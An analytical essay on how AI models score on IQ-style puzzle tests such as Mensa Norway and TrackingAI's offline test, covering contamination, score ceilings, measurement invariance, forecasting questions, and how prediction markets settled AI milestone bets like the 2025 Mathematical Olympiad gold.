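o3 scored 20 points lower on the offline test than on the public one. Contamination is a natural explanation if the tests are equally hard. But if the offline test is harder and the conversion to IQ doesn't allow for it, some or all of the gap could exist without contamination.

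If the offline test were only harder, it should lower every model's score by roughly the same amount. In the April 2025 scores, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 9 points lower offline, o1 Pro 15, o3 20 and GPT-4o 31. These gaps vary enough to suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain them, though chance alone could move each by several points. GPT-4o's offline score was 64, about what guessing earns on Lott's scale. Giving both tests to the same few hundred people would settle the matter. If they also scored 20 points lower offline, difficulty would be enough to explain o3's gap.

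Jaš and Gams, in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (2025), look for signs of contamination in the score trends instead. They note that older models hold up well on the Mensa test while recent models dominate the top of the offline ranking, as expected if the older ones had been trained on the public puzzles. This is reasonable evidence, but their second argument, that Mensa scores rose faster, is weaker. By their figures, the best Mensa score rose by about 60 points between May 2024 and September 2025 and the best offline score by about 55, which is nearly the same. And if the early models had been trained on the answers, their Mensa scores should have started high and risen more slowly.

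Keeping the questions private doesn't stop a model from learning the usual rules of matrix puzzles, such as rotation or adding one shape to another, from thousands of published examples. People can practise too, but not on that scale. Each run of the test also sends the questions to the companies that host the models, so whether the questions stay private depends partly on what those companies do with the data.

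### Where the scale ends

A test cannot distinguish between two models that both answer every question correctly. On Mensa Norway's test, both would score 145, even if one could solve much harder puzzles. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reported such a tie in April 2026 between Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro.

Scores just below the maximum aren't much more informative. If a question in that range is worth 2.5 points, one wrong answer lowers a model's score from 145, which one person in 740 reaches, to 142.5, which about one in 430 reaches. The cause might be a real weakness in the model or a badly worded description of one puzzle.

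More hard questions would help, but the norming sample would still be too small. Among 2,000 people, about three should have an IQ of 145 or more, and the chance of finding even one at 160 or more is about 6%. A publisher would need to test about 32,000 people to expect one at that level, and many times more to estimate how many questions such people usually get right. Because samples are much smaller than that, publishers calculate scores that high mostly by extrapolating from people with lower scores.

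A Yes bet on a model reaching 160 on the Mensa Norway test could therefore never pay, however much AI improved, since no set of answers earns that score. Jaš and Gams projected such impossible scores when they extended the Mensa trend in a straight line, to 160 by May 2026 and 170 by September.

CryptoSlate reported a score of 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, five points above the maximum of 145 on Mensa Norway's page. That score should count as 145 at most if a contract named the test, but if the contract named TrackingAI's chart as its source, the 150 might count, and 160 might be possible after all.

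Some tests are said to measure much higher IQs. The Mega Test has 48 questions and a claimed ceiling above 190, according to *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*. Before a magazine published it, just over 150 members of high-IQ societies took it. With a standard deviation of 16, about one person in 100 million has an IQ of 190 or higher, so 150 people, even from these societies, cannot show which test score corresponds to that IQ. Publication also made the questions available as training data.

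*What AI scores while we can still keep score* avoids the ceiling by using competitions. About 7,000 American students a year qualify for the AIME, a hard mathematics exam, out of roughly 4.1 million people born in the same year. The essay converts that rate, one in 600, to a "Math-IQ" of 144. It converts a place on the six-person American team for the International Mathematical Olympiad to 170.

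This scale can give higher scores because it is based on a population of millions, but most of those people never entered the competition. It measures how rare the achievement is, which depends on training and interest as well as ability, and it covers only mathematics.

### Does the score say anything about other abilities?

A 25-minute puzzle test can be informative about a person because human abilities tend to correlate. People who are good at matrix puzzles are, on average, also better than most at vocabulary and arithmetic. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence that one common factor, which psychologists call g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests and predicts education, job performance and health. If two abilities correlate at 0.6, people who score 130 on one will average 118 on the other, since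 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 118.

The same reasoning fails badly for the models tested in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), an IQ test that psychologists give in person, for six models from 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The researchers left out tasks that require hands, such as arranging blocks, so there was no score for processing speed.

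| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4o's three scores average 116, but that number doesn't describe any of them. Its verbal score is high enough to be called genius, while its perceptual score is so low that a person with it would be expected to need help with daily life. Working memory is also strange to test this way, because a model can reread the digits that a person has to remember.

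Those models are now old, and newer ones do better on visual tasks. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also built a set of 428 harder questions, the AIQ Benchmark, and gave it to six Gemini models. Accuracy on visual pattern completion, the closest match to the Mensa puzzles, rose from 29% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (guessing would give 20%). Accuracy on spotting what was missing from a picture rose from 53% to 80%.

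The paper stresses that models learned to solve algebra problems in words much sooner than the same kind of problem in pictures. This gap appeared in the middle generations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% on both. Models have improved a great deal in their weak areas, though they still score lower on visual tasks than on memory tasks, where Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%. The benchmark compares models with other models, so its results can't be converted into human percentiles.

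Other researchers have looked for a general factor across models, treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test. Haznitrama and colleagues found one across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer measured how much of the variation the factor explains and compared the result with an earlier estimate by Ilić and Gignac. In both studies, the factor explains more of the variation than it does in people.

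| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation from one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer (2026), all complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer (2026), after removing the time trend | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The general factor is strong partly because models improve over time. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer models are likewise better than older ones at nearly everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark. Models that were unusually good for their release date on one benchmark were also unusually good on the others, and the general factor still explained 77%.

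Krakauer also finds signs that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to build models that reason at length before answering. The second group has only four models, though, so the evidence is weak.

The general factor and the lopsided WAIS scores can both be real. A correlation across models means that a model that scores higher than other models on one test probably does so on others, but how it compares with people can still vary from test to test. All six models in the WAIS study could have ranked in the same order on every subtest while each scored about 80 points lower on pictures than on words. So an IQ of 130 may be good evidence that a model is better than one with an IQ of 110, but poor evidence that it can do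 what a person with an IQ of 130 can do.

The general factor also depends on which benchmarks are included. Krakauer's five cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, all in text. Scores on picture puzzles might correlate less strongly with these. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor they found "achievement", because it looked more like acquired knowledge than the ability to solve new problems.

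### The case against human tests, and what survives it

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop interpreting models' scores on human tests as measures of human traits. They compare this practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died.

Their technical argument concerns measurement invariance, the requirement that a test work the same way in both groups. They write the score on question i as

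Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the hidden ability, λᵢ is how strongly the question depends on it, αᵢ is a constant for that question, and εᵢ is noise. If the test is invariant, a person and a model with the same ξ have the same chances of each score on every question. If λᵢ is high for people and near zero for models, the question measures reasoning in people and something else in models. Researchers can check this by estimating the values separately for each group, and Sühr and colleagues think they should have to do so before comparing the totals.

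Cremieux tried a version of this check on Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, using 26 matrix puzzles described in words and 50 attempts. The model gave almost the same answers every time, so there was too little variation to run the formal test. Cremieux instead compared which questions were hard for people and for Claude. Different groups of people found the same questions hard, but Claude's results bore almost no relation to theirs. To see whether the wording was responsible, Cremieux gave the same questions to 36 people on Discord. Their results matched those of the other people and had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's.

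That is good evidence that Claude 3 Opus was not solving the puzzles as people do. It may not apply to current models, and comparing mistakes becomes less useful as models improve, because models that get nearly everything right make too few mistakes to compare with people's.

A model's score on matrix puzzles still seems to give some information about how capable it is compared with other models. When Lott first gave models the unpublished questions in 2024, all of them did worse, but o1 kept a large lead over the rest, according to What's brewing in AI. Memorised answers to the public test can't explain that lead, because the questions had never been public. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that results on their matrix, memory and card-sorting tests correlated positively with standard benchmarks, although they used their own puzzles rather than TrackingAI's.

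A contract on a score of 130 in the offline test needs a stable set of questions and a fixed way of scoring them, and it can be a fair bet even if Sühr and colleagues are right about everything. But a price of 60 cents shouldn't be read as a 60% chance that AI will be as intelligent as the cleverest person in a group of 44. A contract on the raw score, such as 29 right answers out of 35, would pay out in much the same circumstances and be harder to misread.

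## When did a model reach genius-level IQ?

A model first scored above 130 on the Mensa Norway test in April 2025, and on TrackingAI's offline test in July 2026. Other reasonable wordings of the question would put the milestone as early as March 2023 or leave it still open. Depending on the wording, a forecast of "early 2026" could be much too late, much too early or nearly right.

### The scores so far

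Most people see TrackingAI's scores in news reports. Each date below is the report's date, or the model's release date if the report is undated. A dash means the reports give no score.

| Date | Model | Mensa Norway | Offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | – |
| September 2024 | o1 | about 120 | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| November 2025 | Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 | 126 |
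| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 142 | about 130 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | – |
| Early April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (vision), Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | – | 136 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra (vision) | 151 | – |

The evidence is weakest for November 2025. Aigazine's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 142 on Mensa Norway IQ test*, a short, undated item, gives the model an offline score of "about 130". Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* quotes a post from 24 November that put Grok-4 at 126, just behind Gemini 3 Pro. Aigazine's *Grok-4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests, beating top rivals* identifies 126 as Grok-4's offline score, so Gemini 3 Pro probably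 had its own offline score within a week of release. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 147 comes from Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*, written soon after the model came out.

The September 2026 scores make it possible to work out how TrackingAI converts right answers into IQ. According to 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, Claude Fable 5.1 and the vision version of GPT-6 Astra got all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles right in seven attempts in a row. TrackingAI gave them 151, and a single wrong answer would have meant 148. That is three points per answer, the same rate that Lott used for very low scores in 2024. One formula fits the published figures:

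IQ = 46 + 3 × right answers

The formula gives 85 for GPT-4's 13 right answers and 121 for o1's 25, which newsletters reported as 120. It gives 130 for 28 right answers, 133 for 29 and 145 for 33. Mensa Norway reports no human score above 145, so its own scale probably gives 145 for 33, 34 or 35 right answers. The offline test has different questions and may also convert right answers to IQ differently.

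### Why a later record can be lower

GPT-5.4 Pro had a score of 150 in early April 2026. That same month, Pulse gave the world's highest AI score as 145, which was also below GPT-5.2 Pro's 147 from December. There are several ordinary explanations for the lower figure, and no model had become meaningfully worse at puzzles.

Each score is a moving average over seven attempts at 35 puzzles, or 245 answers. Between April and June 2025, o3's score fell from 136 to 135. By the formula, one extra wrong answer among the 245 would have been enough to cause that drop. The difference between 150 and 145 is larger, but still less than two puzzles per attempt. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* includes the same warning about people's scores, that a gap between 145 and 150 may come down to one or two questions.

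The list of models also changes. GPT-5.4 Pro's average of 150 means it got two or three of 245 answers wrong, so it must have solved every puzzle in at least four of its seven attempts. But in September, 网易 reported that only two models had solved puzzle 33, and took them to be the two with full marks. Unless TrackingAI counts solved puzzles in some other way, GPT-5.4 Pro had by then either left the chart or begun to do worse. Pulse's 145 was for the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro, which is listed separately, so the text version may already have been missing from the list Pulse used.

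The ceiling can produce the same effect. A list that followed Mensa Norway's scale would show 145 for any model with 33 or more right answers, and an older list on TrackingAI's longer scale could show 150. This probably didn't happen at Pulse, because the text version would then have been in the tie too.

Pulse also called 145 a massive leap from a top score of 135 in 2025, but 135 was o3's score in June 2025. The April figure of 145 was two points below December's 147.

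These details matter little for judging whether AI is improving, but they would matter to anyone who had bet on a score above 145 in April 2026. Yes would win if the contract used the highest score TrackingAI had ever published, but it might lose if the contract used the top score on the chart on the closing day, because an old model had been removed from the chart.

### Three questions on Metaculus

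Metaculus has had at least three questions about AI and IQ tests. The narrowest was question 3762, isinlor's *Will early 2020 AI solve at least 20%* (2020), about IQ-style puzzles that were new to the AI. It opened on 6 March 2020 and resolved Yes on 11 May. The 92 forecasters' final estimate was 99%. That figure is a poor measure of their foresight because they could keep updating as the result became obvious, but the question had a short deadline and depended on a number that somebody was going to measure anyway.

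The Mensa question, number 3698, opened a day earlier and can stay open until the end of 2099. Between December 2024 and July 2025, its median moved from 3 December 2025 to 26 January 2026.

That slip seems odd at first, because o3's score of 136 on the Mensa Norway test had made headlines in April. CryptoSlate said the score was above the entry threshold for Norway's Mensa chapter. If forecasters had thought the online test counted, the median should have moved to April 2025. Either they had read "admission test" strictly, or most of them hadn't looked at the question since. Only two more people had joined in the meantime.

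Metaculus question 35781, *When will the first AI model exceed 130 IQ*, opened on 30 March 2025. Its full title also rules out any test that was in the model's training data. OpenAI's o3 passed 130 on the public test 18 days later, which would have resolved the question if it had not included the condition about training data.

Its estimate in late 2025 was 2 April 2026. In June 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with 12 forecasters and a median of 30 August 2026. The middle half of forecasts ran from 26 May to 20 December. Gemini 3 Pro's "about 130" had therefore not resolved the question, which is consistent with the word "exceed".

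That median slipped by five months, less than the passing of time alone would have moved it, so the forecasters had become more optimistic. About 58% of the late-2025 forecast was on dates that had passed by early June. Removing that share and scaling up the rest would put the median after 13 October 2026, but the forecasters' new median was in August. With so few people, one newcomer could account for much of the change.

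The rest of this section relies on the titles of the two open-ended questions because a search did not find their detailed resolution criteria. The search also found no ruling on either question after June 2026.

### The date under each wording

| Wording | Earliest known date | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Above 130 on the verbal part of a professional IQ test | March 2023 | ChatGPT |
| Above 130 on Mensa Norway, average of seven attempts | 17 April 2025 | o3 |
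| Above 130 on Mensa Norway, working from the pictures | By April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (vision) |
| Above 140 on Mensa Norway | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Above 145 on Mensa Norway, TrackingAI's scale | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Above 145 on Mensa Norway, Mensa's own scale | Impossible | – |
| Reaches 130 offline, average of seven attempts | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Above 130 offline, best single attempt | Probably November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
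| Above 130 offline, average of seven attempts | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 |
| Above 140 offline | After mid-July 2026, if at all | – |
| 98th percentile on a supervised Mensa admission test | None | – |

The earliest date comes from an experiment described in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, in which a psychologist copied the exact questions from a professional test into the chat window and found the chatbot an almost ideal test taker. According to NetEase, it earned a verbal IQ of 155 on the Wechsler scale but couldn't name the father of Sebastian's children.

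The psychologist could not give ChatGPT the non-verbal parts of the test because it could not see, hear or handle objects. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* says that nearly all popular IQ tests exclude models that work only with written words. A verbal score isn't a full IQ, so a careful resolver would probably reject it. But a contract that said only "scores above 130 on an IQ test" would leave room to argue that a verbal score counts.

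Switching from the public test to the offline test moves the date by 15 months. The offline score took the same 15 months to rise from o3's 116 to GPT-5.6's 136, an average of about 23 days per IQ point. At that rate, if a new human sample were slightly better at puzzles and every model's score fell by three points as a result, the date would be about two months later.

Gemini 3 Pro reached about 130 in November 2025, but no model clearly exceeded that score until GPT-5.6, nearly eight months later. This pause, which the average doesn't show, is why the difference between "reaches" and "exceeds" is so large. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes a year in which leading models could not get past 130 while scores on the public test climbed into the 140s. ETtoday reported a score of exactly 130 for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6's nearest rival.

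A displayed score of 130 may not be exactly 130, because it is a rounded average. On the public test, it could mean anything from 195 to 197 right answers out of 245, or scores from 129.6 to 130.4. Something similar probably applies offline. Gemini 3 Pro's "about 130" might therefore have been below 130, in which case the earliest solid date for "reaches" is also July 2026.

Rounding can also make a score appear to reach a percentile threshold that it narrowly misses. Aigazine's *AI models hit 98th percentile* reported the first Mensa-level score on the offline test. But an IQ of 130 is at the 97.7th percentile, which rounds to 98 but is just below Mensa's cut-off. If the report was about Gemini 3 Pro, as seems likely, its headline was correct only after rounding.

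The rule on attempts matters most when a score is near the threshold. If seven scores average exactly 130 and are not all the same, at least one must be above 130. A contract that counted a model's best attempt would therefore almost certainly have paid out on Gemini 3 Pro, even if its wording required a score that "exceeds" 130. It would also be more likely to pay out the more often someone ran the test. If a model has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, its chance of passing at least once in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

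WikiJob's *What Is the Mensa Norway IQ Test* (2025) explains that only a supervised Mensa test or an approved professional one counts for membership, so Mensa Norway sends people who finish its online quiz to a controlled test. Somebody would have to persuade Mensa or a psychologist to supervise a model, decide how to show it the questions, and publish the result. No one has reported doing this. The models of late 2026 would very likely pass the admission test, so the date now depends mostly on whether anyone arranges it.

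### How wrong were the forecasts?

Readers can compare each median with the dates when o3 scored above 130 on the public test, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 130 on the offline test, and when GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test.

| Forecast median | Public test counts (April 2025) | Reaching 130 offline counts (November 2025) | Exceeding 130 offline counts (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mensa question in December 2024: 3 December 2025 | 7½ months too late | About right | 7½ months too early |
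| Mensa question in July 2025: 26 January 2026 | 9 months too late | 2 months too late | 5½ months too early |
| 130 question in late 2025: 2 April 2026 | Ruled out by the title | 4½ months too late | 3½ months too early |
| 130 question in June 2026: 30 August 2026 | Ruled out by the title | 9 months too late | 1½ months too late |

The December 2024 forecast for the Mensa question falls almost exactly halfway between the first date and the last. The same forecast and models could therefore be used to argue that forecasters underestimate AI, since o3 beat the forecast by 7½ months, or that they fall for hype, since the last date is about 7½ months after the forecast date.

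The gap between any two columns is the same in every row, apart from rounding, because it depends only on when each wording was satisfied. The gap between the first and last columns is 15 months. A forecaster who knew every model's future scores but guessed wrong about which test would count would still have been off by those 15 months. The actual forecast was off by at most half that.

A fair judgement of the forecasts has to use the date that fits the question's wording. The title of the 130 question excludes tests in the training data, which rules out Mensa Norway, and the word "exceed" rules out a tie at 130. If the offline test meets the condition on training data, the answer is July 2026, which makes the late-2025 median 3½ months too early and the June 2026 median 1½ months too late. The date of GPT-5.6's result fell within the middle half of both forecasts. Most of the apparent error,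 such as the nine months between Gemini 3 Pro's score and the June median, therefore comes from using a date that doesn't fit the wording. The rest is ordinary forecasting error from ten or twelve people.

The Mensa question is harder to judge. If it strictly requires a supervised test, the correct date still hasn't come, and the December 2024 median is already a year too early. Little of that error would be about AI ability. Forecasters who expected models to be able to pass by late 2025 were roughly right about ability, but wrong to assume that someone would promptly supervise a test. The question depended on both, which makes its three-year interquartile range easier to defend.

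Lott's own forecast has the same weakness. In September 2024, The Deep Dive reported that he expected AIs to break 140 in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score on the public test in November 2025, slightly earlier than he expected, but the best score on the offline test was still four points short in mid-July 2026.

### A better contract

A longer set of rules in March 2025 could have prevented most of these problems. The version below keeps the aim of the 130 question, a high score on unpublished puzzles.

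| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Test | TrackingAI's offline test, with the questions that were in use when betting opened |
| Norms | A conversion table with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, published before betting opens and then frozen |
| Model | One named version that the public can use, at one stated setting, without web search or other tools |
| Input format | The written descriptions of the puzzles, with no pictures |
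| Attempts | The first seven complete attempts, all counted; a refused or unreadable answer may be repeated ten times and is then wrong |
| Threshold | The unrounded average of the seven scores is above 130 |
| Tie rule | An average of exactly 130 does not count |
| Date | The day of the seventh attempt, whenever the score is published |
| Source | TrackingAI's table of right answers per attempt, with a saved copy; news reports and other sites do not count |
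| Fallback | If TrackingAI closes or replaces the test, a tester named in advance runs the saved questions; if that is impossible within 60 days, all stakes are returned |

The contract needs a rule on attempts because outsiders don't know exactly how TrackingAI handles them. CryptoSlate says that TrackingAI repeats a refused prompt up to ten times, but it is describing the political quiz, in which a model agrees or disagrees with statements. It isn't clear whether the same limit applies to puzzles. CryptoSlate also reported a seven-run average for o3 in the week of the model's release, although 网易 describes the tests as weekly. TrackingAI may test new models more often at first, or an early average may include fewer than seven attempts. A contract shouldn't pay out until all seven are complete, because one or two lucky attempts could inflate an earlier average.

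Naming a single source in a contract has also become more important. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes AI IQ, a startup project that has estimated the IQs of more than 50 models and placed them on a bell curve. Some technologists found the charts useful, but some researchers called the whole framework misleading. If a contract named only "a recognised AI IQ ranking", traders could cite whichever site favoured their side.

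Under these rules, GPT-5.6 would probably have settled the bet in July 2026. Gemini 3 Pro's result would have depended on the raw answers, which is better than arguing about the word "about". A new contract would need a threshold higher than 130, say 145. Somebody would first have to check that the offline test can give a score that high, or traders might be betting on a score that no model could get.

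The IQ cut-off is still the most arbitrary term. A cut-off of 140 is as defensible as 130 for the word "genius", and it would have moved the date on the public test by seven months. The number of attempts is also arbitrary, since five or twenty would be as reasonable as seven. Written descriptions favour models that process text better than images. The norms for the offline test are another weak point, because freezing the table prevents later changes but doesn't make the original human sample larger or more typical.

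Secrecy is harder to fix with a rule. Traders can't inspect the offline questions or the answer key without spoiling the test, so they have to trust Lott's scoring. The contract could give a sealed copy to a second person, but traders would have to trust that person too. The original condition was that the test not be in the training data, which only the company behind the model could confirm. The contract instead uses a test that Lott says he has kept off the internet.

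## Who decides the outcome: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad bets

Someone has to decide the outcome of even a carefully written contract. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested an AI system on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Both systems solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. People had been betting on such a result since 2022. One contract on it was settled as Yes and another as No. On a third, with $1 million in trades, the final price of a Yes share was a tenth of a cent.

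### Six kinds of judge

On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually resolves it too. The author reads the news and picks Yes, No, a percentage or "N/A", which cancels the bets. Traders who disagree can argue in the comments or ask the site's moderators to step in. This is quick and cheap, but authors make mistakes, and they may have bets on their own questions. In the question *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, a newcomer offered bets on eight Olympiads, believing they were all pen-and-paper contests. A trader replied that the physics Olympiad has 20 points for experiments and 30 for theory, so a system that can't do experiments can score at most 60%. By then, the site's automatic summary had already added the newcomer's belief to the rules.

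Sometimes the platform's staff take over a question. They are usually more neutral than the author, but they have to interpret rules that somebody else wrote, and traders have nobody higher to appeal to. Manifold's staff took over the site's best-known Olympiad market and also opened a version of it in a sweepstakes currency that users could exchange for prizes. According to a reply to a trader in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the criteria were "not really good enough" for the sweepstakes version. The site voided that version on 9 December 2024, seven months before the Olympiad, but kept the same criteria for play money. The two versions have the same title, so readers could easily mistake the "resolved Dec 9" on the sweepstakes page for the verdict on the main market.

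A question's author can also name an outside judge, wait for that person's statement, and resolve the question to match. For the IQ bet, the obvious choice would be TrackingAI's Maxim Lott. The judge will probably know the subject well, but may never give a ruling, or may give one that doesn't fit the options. Traders can ask for a clarification but can't make the judge answer.

Kalshi writes formal terms for each contract and pays out according to a source it names. Under *IMOAI*, Kalshi's Olympiad contract, betting would close at 10 a.m. New York time after a win, and Kalshi would pay by the next day. Later changes to the result would not count, a rule similar to the one that hurt traders in the Oscars market. Kalshi could delay payment by starting a review "at its sole discretion". A trader who dislikes the decision can complain to the CFTC, but the regulator might not intervene.

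A dispute in February 2026 tested that discretion. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the Super Bowl halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone, and traders disagreed about whether this was a performance. According to *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, which seems to favour No. But Kalshi decided the case was ambiguous and paid out at the last prices before it froze trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. A trader who had bought No at 90 cents therefore lost 16 cents per contract, even though Kalshi never ruled that Cardi B had performed. One Yes holder complained to the CFTC, seeking about $3,700. The CFTC distanced itself, since it doesn't write the exchanges' rulebooks.

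Polymarket resolved its own contract on Cardi B to Yes, and traders disputed that too, Fortune (2026) reported. Its main exchange uses UMA, a cryptocurrency protocol, to settle contracts. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the outcome stands if nobody objects within a short period. An objector must also post a bond, which discourages frivolous objections. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote on it, and their vote is normally final. Votes are in proportion to tokens, so a few large holders can decide the result, and they may have money on the contract they are judging.

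The last method is a poll or an expert panel. At the deadline, an organiser asks a group of experts whether the milestone has happened and takes the majority answer. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI has a small panel as its fallback. Panels are useful for milestones that no test can settle, but the choice of members can decide the answer. A majority also hides disagreement. If 11 of 20 experts say that AI has reached human level, Yes is paid in full, and journalists may report that it has, even though nearly half the panel disagreed.

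### Two gold-medal scores

Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced the company's result first. According to his statement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, an experimental model worked through the official problems in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. OpenAI organised the grading itself, which made some readers suspicious.

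Google DeepMind (2025) had the Olympiad's coordinators grade an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think by the same criteria as the students' work, and they certified its 35 points. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday. A contract on the first company to reach gold could therefore have paid out on either one, depending on whether it accepted a company's own grading.

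The grading mattered because both scores were exactly at the cutoff for gold. Each problem is worth seven points, so five perfect solutions earn 35, and losing one point on one proof would have meant silver and changed the outcome of a bet on gold. A commenter on OpenAI's announcement thought that stricter judges might have taken off that point, but that this would have made little difference to what the result showed about AI.

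Even the treatment of ties could determine a price. Manifold's *Google beats OpenAI in the IMO 2025?*, which would pay half if the companies tied, was at 48%. A sister market that would pay nothing for a tie was at 2%. If both prices were right, Google had a 2% chance of an outright win. The other 46 points in the first market had to come from ties, which paid half, so the chance of a tie was 92%. That left 6% for an OpenAI win. Someone who saw only one of these markets might have concluded that the contest was even, or that Google had almost no chance.

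The main contracts on whether an AI would get gold also differed in their conditions and their judges.

| Contract | What Yes required | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the Yudkowsky–Christiano bet | Either man acknowledges that an AI got gold | The two men | Yes |
| Manifold, detailed rules | A gold score within the students' time limits, reported by 20 August | The question's author | Ruling not found; the rules point to Yes |
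| Manifold, public models only | A gold score from a model that outsiders could use before the contest | The question's author | No, on 29 July |
| Polymarket | A gold medal, with two prize bodies as the source | Polymarket's UMA process | Official ruling not found; the last prices imply No |
| Kalshi | One of the same two prizes | Kalshi | Ruling not found; the terms point to No |

### A bet between two people

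Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are AI safety researchers who have long disagreed about how suddenly AI will become powerful. In late 2021, they looked for a prediction on which they differed and settled on the Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that, for at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, an AI built beforehand could win gold. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or higher.

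Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credit as forecasters rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%, and log₂(16/8) = 1. If none did, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, since log₂(92/84) is about 0.13. This smaller amount was fair because both men had thought that gold was unlikely.

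Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, set up a market on the bet. The market would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Chen later confirmed that this applied even if the two disagreed, though he would first give them time to reach an agreement. This made Yes easier to get than requiring both to agree, because one of them stood to gain from announcing a success. An acknowledgement from Christiano would be much stronger evidence, since he would be conceding the bet.

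The rules left it unclear which event Christiano and Yudkowsky had to acknowledge. Christiano's version was about an AI built before the Olympiad, but Yudkowsky had written about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". An AI built in October that solved July's problems would fit Yudkowsky's description but not Christiano's.

Traders noticed this early and argued about it for months. In early 2025, they debated whether a new model could settle the bet by taking the 2024 Olympiad. A trader called AdamK thought this would settle it "at least in spirit", without waiting until July, provided that OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen the problems. Eric Neyman replied that the words "built before the IMO" ruled this out, and bought 10,000 mana of No. Another trader worried that one of the two men who made the bet would claim to have been right in spirit but admit to having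 lost by the letter, leaving the market without a clear answer. Christiano said in the comments on Manifold that he would count only the 2025 contest. His ruling removed one route to Yes and so changed the value of traders' bets five months before the contest.

Yudkowsky was less specific. When a trader on Manifold asked how likely he was to rule on a borderline case, he replied that he expected the two men to work out how the debate had been settled, and hoped they would explain it in enough detail for the market to use. Some traders would have preferred a precise rule. One complained that markets on how people resolve their own bets are always underspecified and partly "based on vibes".

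Before the Olympiad, Christiano set out on Manifold how he would judge the bet:

- The AI could write formal proofs that a computer can check or ordinary proofs like a student's. It could generate many candidates, but it had to choose one to submit for grading.
- Only complete solutions would count, with no credit for partial ones.
- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and didn't want to argue over six points or seven.
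- The software, the computers and the choice of settings all had to be in place before the contest. A company couldn't try a hundred systems separately and report only the one that won.
- The system had to finish each day's three problems within four and a half hours.

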